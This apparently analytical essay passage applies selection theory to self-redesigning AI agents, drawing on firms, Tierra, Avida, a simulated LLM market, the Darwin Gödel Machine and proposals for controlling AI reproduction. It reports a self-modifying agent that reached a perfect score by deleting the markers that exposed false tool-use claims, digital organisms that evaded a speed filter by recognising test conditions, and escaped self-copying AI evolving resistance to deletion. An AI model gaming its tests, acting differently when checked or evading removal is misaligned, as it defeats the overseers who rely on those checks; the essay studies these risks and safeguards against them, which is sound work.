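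Extra variants always speed up adaptation, though each one adds less than the one before. If a single variant can close at most half of the gap, no number of variants can close more than half before learning begins. If a variant could close the whole gap, the benefit of *n* variants would grow as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which has no limit but rises very slowly. An agent that uses resources on each variant should therefore stop adding them at some point. When a variant takes a twentieth of the resources of a round of learning, Lo and Zhao calculate that total resource use is lowest with nine variants for the easiest problems, five when a variant can close at most half of the gap, and three when it can close at most a fifth.

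When speed matters more than cost, an agent should generate as many variants as it can. Lo and Zhao give the example of OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents tried different approaches at once, shared their intermediate findings, and reached a solution in about 88 hours. The agents were searching for a proof rather than better versions of themselves, but the same reasoning about cost and speed applies.

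#### Improving towards the wrong target

If the evaluator has the wrong target, the agents approach it as quickly as they would the right one, and extra variants get them there sooner. The evaluator registers this as progress. But selection still depends on real success, so the lineage with the right behaviour slowly grows relative to the others.

The correction is slowest when the target is almost right. If the agents aim at 0.55 when the best value is 0.6, then within about six generations they eliminate 99 per cent of the loss that the evaluator measures. The remaining real loss, by the formula, is then 0.005. A correct lineage that starts as one in 10,000 takes about 1,800 generations to reach half of the population. It would have taken about 114 if the other agents had never changed their behaviour.

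Selection can correct a faulty evaluator's mistake only if some lineage already has the right behaviour and does not follow that evaluator. If every agent uses the same evaluator, redesign removes the variation that could have exposed the mistake. Using several independent evaluators would preserve some of that variation, but selection could then also act on the resulting differences between agents.

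The model assumes that the best behaviour is a single number and that every variant moves in the intended direction. A problem like writing better software has many solutions, and nobody can measure the distance to the best one. Agents working on such a problem are more likely to diverge, as Harris's programs do.

### Firms

Firms have redesigned themselves deliberately for centuries while competing for customers, and economists have long disagreed about whether this amounts to natural selection.

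Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a market selects firms whatever their owners intend. Firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whether the profit came from planning or luck. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still moving. They had no foresight, though an observer might praise them for it. If someone moved the petrol to a different road, the pattern of travel would change without any traveller choosing a new route.

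In the same way, an industry can respond to higher wages even if no firm adjusts its workforce. Firms that already used less labour per machine now have lower costs than their rivals. They survive more often, so the average firm uses less labour per machine. In the Price equation, the transmission term is zero and selection accounts for the whole change.

Alchian knew that survival can also depend on chance, and illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may therefore have been lucky, and we cannot tell without knowing how many firms started with it.

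Alchian chose the travellers as an extreme case. He added that real managers copy successful firms and try new things, and proposed that imitation, innovation and profit correspond to heredity, mutation and selection. A firm can even innovate by accident, when it copies a rival badly and the mistake proves useful.

The economist Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that biological analogies leave out human decisions. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, explains that Penrose thought any theory of the firm had to include conscious motives such as the pursuit of profit, and that a biological analogy without them was a bad one. She thought that treating innovations as chance mutations left them unexplained, when they can be understood as people's attempts to achieve something. The objection was also political, because comparing the growth of firms to a law of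 nature gave it an "aura of 'naturalness' and even inevitability" and drew attention away from questions of ethics and public policy.

Penrose was right that selection does not explain where a new product or method comes from. But Alchian's argument requires only that firms differ in ways that affect their profits, so innovations don't have to be random. Firms run by people with excellent motives still go bankrupt if their rivals' plans work better. Late in life, Penrose became more sympathetic to evolutionary thinking in economics. According to Levallois, she told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion and no longer took human deliberation for granted.

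#### How much firms inherit

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky objects that firms inherit too little. Much of a firm's character comes from its senior staff, and a chief executive cannot divide in two when the firm sets up a subsidiary, so selection on firms hardly accumulates. Yudkowsky adds that even if firms copied themselves perfectly, they have had at most ten generations to evolve.

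Incompetent firms go bankrupt, so the firms we see are more competent than a random sample. Yudkowsky compares this to stars. Stars that exploded soon after forming are missing from the night sky, but we don't expect stars to develop complicated organs for burning longer, because new stars don't inherit the features of old ones.

Yudkowsky also compares how much information design and selection supply. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If half of all firms go bankrupt in each generation, selection supplies one bit per generation, or ten bits in ten generations. A complicated business plan might take hundreds or thousands of bits to describe, so people must have supplied nearly all of them, and selection added a few.

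The argument about inheritance assumes that firms pass on their features mainly to the firms they create. One reader replied that other companies are likely to copy a successful idea without anything like biological reproduction. Another answered that companies often fail to copy such ideas, citing statistical quality control, which few American manufacturers had adopted by the mid-1980s although advocates had promoted it to them since the 1930s.

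If selection among firms is weak because inheritance is poor and generations are few, it could be much stronger among AI agents that redesign themselves just as deliberately. Neither obstacle applies to these agents, because they can copy their files exactly and install one another's tools in seconds.

#### Improvement within firms and shifts between them

Economists measure the two processes by dividing an industry's productivity growth into improvement within firms and shifts between firms. Let $s_i$ be firm *i*'s share of the industry, $p_i$ its productivity, and $s_i'$ its share at the end of the period. If no firms enter or leave, the change in average productivity is

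$$\Delta P = \sum_i p_i\,\Delta s_i + \sum_i s_i'\,\Delta p_i.$$

This is the Price equation with market share in place of the number of copies. The first sum is the selection term, and the second is the transmission term.

Suppose two firms each have half of a market, with productivities of 100 and 120. Both improve by 10 per cent, and the better firm's share rises to 60 per cent. Average productivity rises from 110 to 123.2. The shift between firms accounts for 2 of the 13.2 points, or about 15 per cent, and improvement within firms accounts for the rest.

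Those percentages depend partly on the weights used. An economist who weighted the firms' improvements by their original shares would attribute 11 points to improvement within firms, 2 to the shift, and 0.2 to both together. Firms that open or close during the period need a further term, because their productivity can't be measured at both the start and the end.

Selection can be important even when much of an industry's improvement happens within firms. If 80 of an industry's 100 firms copy a better method from the other 20, and no firm grows or shrinks, the whole gain counts as improvement within firms. But if we treat the method as the replicator, this is selection, because 80 new copies of the better method have replaced the old one. Similarly, when AI agents borrow each other's tools, improvement within agents can also be selection among tools.

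### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine offers a more direct test, because its designers could switch off redesign and selection separately. Its agents rewrite their own code, and an archive keeps every version that can still edit software. On SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three restricted versions, all of which started from an agent that solved 20 per cent of the tasks:

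| Version | Tasks the best agent solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% |
| Keeps the archive, but the original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% |
| Agents edit themselves, but there is no archive | 23.0% |

The version without an archive is close to Harris's single line. Each agent modified itself, and the new version replaced the old one unless the new one could no longer edit code. Self-modification alone added only 3 points. One bad edit made every later improvement harder, and the system had no other branch to return to.

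With the archive but the original agent making all the edits, the score rose by 19 points. Using the archive and letting improved agents make the edits added 30 points, 8 more than the two separate gains combined. Better agents seem to have made better edits, and the archive preserved them. The order was the same on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. The full system scored 38 per cent, compared with 30 when it always built on the best agent, 28 with a fixed editor, and 14 without an archive, which was no better than the original agent.

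Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, and the scores averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The 3-point gain without an archive may therefore be noise, but the 27-point gap between that version and the full system is much too large to be noise.

These results complicate Yudkowsky's comparison of information. About half of the 80 new agents could still edit code, so the archive ended with around 40 members. Picking one of 40 supplies between five and six bits, far fewer than a typical edit contains. But removing the archive eliminated nine tenths of the gain. A few bits can matter a great deal if they determine which design all later edits build on.

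The system started with a single agent, so all the variation in the archive came from deliberate edits. Even when agents tried to add the same feature, such as a more precise editing tool, they wrote it in different ways, and some versions worked much better than others. Many edits also failed. In the full system, only 51 per cent of new agents kept the ability to edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the original agent made all the edits. Redesign became more reliable as the agents improved, but they still fell far short of the foresight that would make selection unnecessary.

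The best agent's ancestors include two, from the 4th and 56th rounds, that scored lower than their own parents. A system that always built on the highest scorer would probably have abandoned them. This fits Harris's point that the success of a lineage depends on what its members can go on to design.

On SWE-bench, the improvements also carried over to other language models. Zhang and colleagues had run the system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the tasks and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23 and 33 per cent. But the agent that had evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini beat the original by only about one percentage point when run with either Claude model. The fitness of an inherited edit therefore depends on the language model as well as on the code.

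Zhang and colleagues also saw an agent improve towards the wrong target. In a separate test, they wanted agents to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. As Lo and Zhao describe it, one agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that revealed such claims. The test was automatic, as Harris recommends, but an agent could still score well by cheating. Zhang and colleagues warn that if tests leave out safety, repeated self-improvement could make such problems worse with each generation, though they found no sign that their agents were malicious.

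People chose the tests and the rule for picking parents, but some other systems give agents more control over how they change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two of them, Hyperagents and the Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Branches of such a system could then differ in how they search for improvements as well as in the improvements they have found. A branch with a better search method could outgrow the others even if its current agents were no better.

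## Can reproduction be controlled, from outside or from within?

Agents that learn or rewrite themselves will probably keep producing heritable differences, so anyone who wants to prevent selection may have to control which agents multiply, as people do in Harris's model. People could control reproduction from outside, by deciding which agents get copied and removing the rest. A population might also control its own reproduction from within, through an authority that all its members obey or members who put the group ahead of their own survival.

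### Tierra and Avida

Müller and colleagues' example of ecosystem conditions is Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built to see what self-copying programs would become. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Programs took turns using the processor, and the simulator flipped about one random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Once the memory was 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper made room by deleting programs, usually the oldest or those that had made the most errors.

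Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, although Ray had not designed any. Programs in Tierra find their own parts by searching for short marker patterns. One kind of parasite arose when a single flipped bit turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and its offspring lacked the copying routine. They could still reproduce by running a neighbour's routine, which Tierra allowed. Ray (1996), in *parasites*, reports that such programs could copy themselves almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had only about half as much to copy.

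Some hosts then evolved resistance, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite took over the parasite's processor and used it to copy itself. This drove the parasites extinct. Ray told the University of Delaware Messenger that this inventiveness was a surprise. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the founder.

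Ray found that preventing random copying errors did not stop evolution once a community was sufficiently complex, because parasites still moved pieces of code from one program to another.

Ray contained the programs by running them only on the simulated computer. The real computer treated them as data, so they were no more dangerous than a text file. Ray warned that programs evolving in a real computer's machine code could be hard to eradicate because they would keep changing. But Ray also thought ordinary machine code might be too brittle for much evolution.

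Charles Ofria tried to stop programs from getting faster inside a similar world called Avida. Its programs also copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for memory and processor time, as Fortuna (2022) explains in *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism*. They can speed up their own copying by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand harmful mutations, and needed to exclude improvements in speed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts three attempts:

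1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then rose. The test always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received them.
2. Ofria gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. Programs then evolved that performed the useful tasks only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards.
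3. Ofria tracked copying rates along each lineage and deleted any program that would have outpaced its ancestors. This worked.

The successful filter tracked the actual copying rate instead of predicting it from a single test. It also needed complete access to every program and its ancestry. Ofria had that access because Avida was a closed world, but nobody has it for programs spread across the internet.

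### Selection by market rules

People can control the rules of reproduction and still not control what evolves. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that all ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each task. New agents inherited only this prompt. In each of 25 rounds, every agent was given the same arithmetic problem to solve, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers.

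Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for each token, the word fragments that a model writes in. When an agent went bankrupt, a program replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The language model reworded the prompts without information about what the market rewarded. For comparison, Pilgrim and colleagues ran populations without money, in which the program replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

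| Version | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens used, first and last round | Final agents from the leading lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 47% |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 93% |
| No money | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 32% |

The fines produced accurate agents, while the token charges produced agents that answered briefly and were usually wrong. By the end, prompts in the market with token charges included instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". No agent had planned this, because they never learned the payment rules or their own results and had no memory of earlier rounds. Accuracy fell because the model usually has to write out its working to get such sums right. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all the agents, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones.

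The payment rules made selection strong. An agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in its fifth round, while one that used 160 lasted until its seventeenth. In the market with fines, an agent had to answer 80 per cent of the problems correctly to break even. By the end, agents averaged 94 per cent and earned about 70 units a round, so few went bankrupt and selection weakened.

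Accuracy also rose without money, though ten runs were too few to rule out chance. If the rise was real, the model tended to make prompts more thorough when it reworded them. This bias belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. It may explain some of the gain in the market with fines, but selection outweighed it in the market with token charges.

The program replaced an average of 0.74 agents a round in the market with fines and 1.99 in the market with token charges. If a generation means replacing as many agents as the population contains, the 25 rounds amounted to about one generation with fines and two and a half with token charges. So few generations leave little time for cumulative selection, but a single founder's descendants still took over completely in eight of the ten runs with token charges.

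Hendrycks argues that competition selects even when people think they are in charge, and Boudry and Friederich reply that people still choose. Here the experimenters wrote the payment rules and their program made every copy, so the agents' conditions were closer to a breeder's than to an ecosystem's. Yet nobody chose inaccuracy, which spread because the rules charged for tokens and the model's briefer agents were also less accurate. A market that also fined mistakes might have produced agents that were both brief and accurate. The danger of inaccuracy spreading is greatest where customers pay for each token and cannot check the answers.

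### Does eradication breed resistance?

The agents in this market could not multiply unless a program copied them. But Müller and colleagues point out that experiments have found some AI models can copy themselves. If such agents escaped, people would try to delete them, and a partly successful attempt could leave survivors that are harder to remove. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which have favoured resistant bacteria. They argue that any attempt to control evolving AI that is less than 100 per cent efficient will select for the ability to evade control.

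Suppose each agent makes four copies a round and then shuts down. Defenders delete 90 per cent of ordinary copies but only half of the copies of a resistant variant, so an ordinary agent leaves 0.4 surviving copies on average and a resistant one leaves two. If ten of a million agents are resistant at the start, the population falls to about 2,900 after seven rounds, and the deletions would appear to be working. Ten rounds later the population is above a million again, and almost all of the agents are resistant.

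Defenders do not need to delete every copy, though. If they deleted 80 per cent of the resistant copies, a resistant agent would leave 0.8 surviving copies on average and the whole population would die out. Eradication works if every variant, including any that appears during the effort, leaves fewer than one surviving copy on average. This is difficult but possible, and Boudry notes that people have eradicated one infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort against many.

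Boudry accepts that feral AI would be very hard to eradicate, but expects a long contest like the one over computer viruses, which neither side has won in decades. A new virus has an advantage at first, and some viruses alter their own code to escape detection, but defenders catch up long before every computer is infected. Boudry thinks feral AI could threaten human survival only if it improved itself too fast for anyone to respond, which he considers very implausible.

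However, the history of computer viruses is weak evidence about whether defenders could keep pace with programs that redesign themselves, because people write nearly all new viruses. In the example above, the resistant agents needed ten rounds to recover. Defenders would have ten weeks to find a weakness in the resistant variant if a round took a week, but only ten hours if it took an hour. Defenders could also use AI, so the outcome would depend on which side adapted faster.

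### Proposals to govern reproduction

Keeping agents from multiplying is probably easier than removing them afterwards. Müller and colleagues call for complete central control of AI reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry supports a ban on self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh try to turn such aims into rules that an inspector could check.

Rana and Singh argue that regulators should ask whether a system can "become a lineage", as well as how capable it is. Current rules mostly concern a model's abilities, intended use and human oversight. Those rules can fail to cover the change from a system that its developers update occasionally to a population of agents that persist, change and compete. Rana and Singh mention Continual Harness, a method that lets an agent revise its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run.

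Besides assessing the five properties on their list, they would make the release of a powerful agent depend on several safeguards. Every variant would carry a revocable digital signature, so computers that checked signatures could refuse to run a withdrawn version. Agents would run in isolated environments, with an independent log of their riskiest actions. Developers would also have to specify shutdown tests in advance and show that an agent still accepts correction under unfamiliar conditions. Records of each agent's ancestry would cover its prompts, memories and tools, any models merged into it, and the reward models used to train it.

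Such records could make something like Ofria's third filter possible outside a closed world, because an inspector could compare each version with its ancestors and notice a spreading trait. In the market with token charges, an inspector would have seen one family of terse prompts taking over. Rana and Singh's bans on agents deploying themselves or acquiring cloud computers would have made no difference there, because the agents could do neither.

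The rules would work least well against agents that had already escaped, because nobody would be keeping records of them and they could run on computers whose owners ignored signatures. A single country or company that rejected the rules could also supply the lineage that spreads, much as one colony in a hundred supplied everyone at Hanson's frontier.

### A single authority

A singleton would remove that gap by leaving nobody outside its control. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) requires that it be able to prevent threats from inside and outside, and control the major features of its territory. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

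A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a powerful AI. It could even exist without a central institution. Bostrom suggests that one might form if all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, or if everyone adopted a moral code that required its followers to favour each other. Once enough agents followed and enforced such a code, the rest would have a selfish reason to join.

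Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* explains why such an authority might be necessary. In one scenario, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs because this is efficient, until the economy is thriving but nobody is conscious. In another, humour, play and art disappear because they no longer help anyone to compete. These outcomes can happen without anyone wanting them, because those who keep such things lose ground to those who give them up.

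Bostrom proposes a coordinated effort to change which ways of life are fittest. In the example of types A and B, an authority could cancel A's 10 per cent advantage by deleting one in eleven of its copies, or by a tax with the same effect. The selection term would then be zero even though the population still contained both types. Encryption and exact copying are meant to remove the differences between agents, whereas a singleton could keep those differences but stop them from affecting reproduction. Bostrom points out that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and might use evolutionary methods to increase that variety.

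To do this, the authority would have to know which traits affect copying and by how much. Ofria's first two filters failed at a simpler version of this task, in a world where one person could inspect everything. A singleton would also have to keep checking, since a new variant might gain an advantage that the tax did not cover.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, but does not assume it would be good. If one state among many adopts a ruinous system, others may overtake it, its people may leave, or better ideas may arrive from abroad. None of these remedies would be available under a bad singleton, because nothing would exist outside it. Surveillance and mind control might also make it permanent.

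An authority needs police, inspectors and administrators. If these are agents that can be copied and changed, the authority also has to prevent selection among its own staff, a difficulty similar to the one Ellen raised about components.

### Superorganisms of copies

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a staff that might stay loyal, made up of copies of one uploaded mind that are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Shulman calls such a group a superorganism, by analogy with colonies of ants or bees.

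The copies could stay loyal because the group would keep replacing them from a saved state. Suppose a period of work has a one in 1,000 chance of changing a copy's values. If each copy served as the template for the next, the original values would probably be lost within 1,000 periods, like a goal passed through 1,000 redesigns. If the group instead made all 1,000 copies from the same saved state and deleted each after one period, on average only one would change its values. The group could also test the saved mind exhaustively before copying it, because the results would apply to every new copy.

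A fresh copy, however, has learned nothing from its predecessors' work. Shulman suggests saving a new state after a copy has acquired useful knowledge, but each new state also preserves any change in values that came with the knowledge. In the example, saving a new state every 100 periods would put ten steps between the original and the thousandth period, and the values would have about a 99 per cent chance of surviving all ten. A superorganism could therefore learn slowly at little risk, or learn faster and check its values more often.

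The method requires copies that accept deletion. Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would let them accept it. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone with that view might regard being deleted and replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death.

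Willing copies would also be more productive. A group could save a mind when it was rested and at its best, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete it when the task was done. Shulman estimates this might multiply output severalfold. The group could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the best one and delete the others. Uploaded minds that wanted to keep living could not work this way. Shulman expects that if people could copy minds freely, wages would fall to the cost of running a copy. Even a modestly more productive group could then outbid its rivals for computers, so selection would favour superorganisms over individuals.

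Selection between superorganisms would continue even if no copy inside them changed its values. Groups founded on different minds would have different aims and abilities, and the more productive ones would expand. Shulman warns that competition could push groups into risky experiments on their own minds, including changes that raised output but might cause insanity or alter their values. A group that refused might no longer be able to afford the computers it ran on.

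Competition could also turn violent. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy an enemy but provoke retaliation that killed 90 per cent of the attacker's population. People who each wanted to survive would consider that a disaster. A superorganism might consider it routine, because it could use captured resources to build new hardware and replace its losses with new copies.

Shulman sees a singleton as the way to end this competition, and superorganisms as a way to build one. Two groups that distrusted each other could form joint teams of inspectors, with copies from both sides, to watch for violations of a treaty. The inspectors could send only short, public messages and would regularly return to a saved state, to keep them from leaking military secrets. The superorganisms could build a worldwide authority by adding more groups to such arrangements. Shulman concludes that uploaded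 minds might make unrestrained competition less likely, but a singleton with bad values more likely.

### Selection among the body's cells

The human body resembles a superorganism that has to control its own members. Nearly all of its tens of trillions of cells descend from one fertilised egg and help keep the body alive, but they also mutate and compete for space.

The body restrains this selection in several ways. Enzymes correct most copying errors and repair damaged DNA. A badly damaged cell usually stops dividing or destroys itself, partly through the gene TP53. Most cells divide only when they receive signals from their surroundings, and many can divide only a limited number of times because the protective caps on their chromosomes shorten with each division. Immune cells kill some of the abnormal cells that remain. In the skin and the lining of the mouth and gullet, only cells in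 the deeper layers divide. Cells that leave these layers move to the surface and fall off within weeks, so a mutation can last only if it occurs in a cell that stays below.

Even so, mutant cells spread widely. A *driver mutation* helps a cell's descendants multiply at the expense of their neighbours, and a *clone* is the group of cells descended from one mutant. Iñigo Martincorena and colleagues sequenced 74 cancer-related genes in the healthy gullets of nine organ donors aged 20 to 75. According to the review *From chronic airway injury to lung cancer*, mutations in NOTCH1 affected 12 to 80 per cent of the cells in older donors, and mutations in TP53 affected 2 to 37 per cent. In sun-exposed eyelid skin, 18 to 32 per cent of the cells carried driver mutations, with about 140 such mutations per square centimetre.

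Yokoyama and colleagues examined 682 tiny samples of gullet and found that clones with driver mutations begin to appear in early childhood and grow with age, much faster in people who drink alcohol. *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale* extended the search to 1,042 samples from the lining of the mouth. Its sequencing method makes fewer than five errors per billion DNA letters, so it can detect very small clones. The study found 46 genes in which mutations helped cells to spread, and more than 62,000 driver mutations. *Uncovering the hidden mutational landscape of the oral epithelium*, a commentary, describes the healthy lining of the mouth as a collection of small clones under detectable selection.

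These numbers are evidence against the idea that internal control can abolish selection. The body has several overlapping restraints on its cells, yet cells with an advantage still take over large parts of some tissues within one lifetime. Most of that tissue keeps working, however. *From chronic airway injury to lung cancer* emphasises that a driver mutation does not guarantee cancer. A cell in the gullet may outgrow its neighbours but still respond to the other restraints, so its clone spreads without forming a tumour. This suggests that, for a superorganism, keeping selection among copies harmless may be more realistic than preventing it.

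The body also starts again in every generation, somewhat as Shulman's group returns to a saved state. A child develops from one egg and one sperm, so it doesn't inherit the mutant clones in its parents' skin or esophagus. But selection also acts on the line of cells that produces eggs and sperm. Slaughter (2026), in *Article Watch*, lists a 2025 study by Neville and colleagues that found extensive positive selection among the cells that give rise to sperm. A mutation that helps those cells multiply can reach more sperm, whether or not it is good for the child.

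Software could be easier to control than cells in some respects. A cell has no protected original to compare its DNA with, whereas a computer can instantly check a file against a master copy. The body can start again only once a generation, but a group of digital copies could do so every hour. Copies that understood the problem could also deliberately look for mutants. These advantages hold only if the copies don't need to keep much of what they learn.

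In other respects the comparison is too reassuring. Mutant cells almost never leave the body, so their lineages die with it, but a rogue copy might escape to other computers and keep multiplying after the group that produced it collapsed. Each new body also has to contain its mutant cells for only a few decades, while a singleton meant to last for millions of years would have to restrain its members for far longer.

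The body's restraints on its cells are a product of selection. Animals that died young of cancer left fewer offspring, so better restraints spread over hundreds of millions of years. Competing superorganisms would face similar pressure to control their copies, because a group that failed to do so would lose to its rivals. A singleton would have no rivals, so no better-controlled group could replace it if its restraints began to fail.
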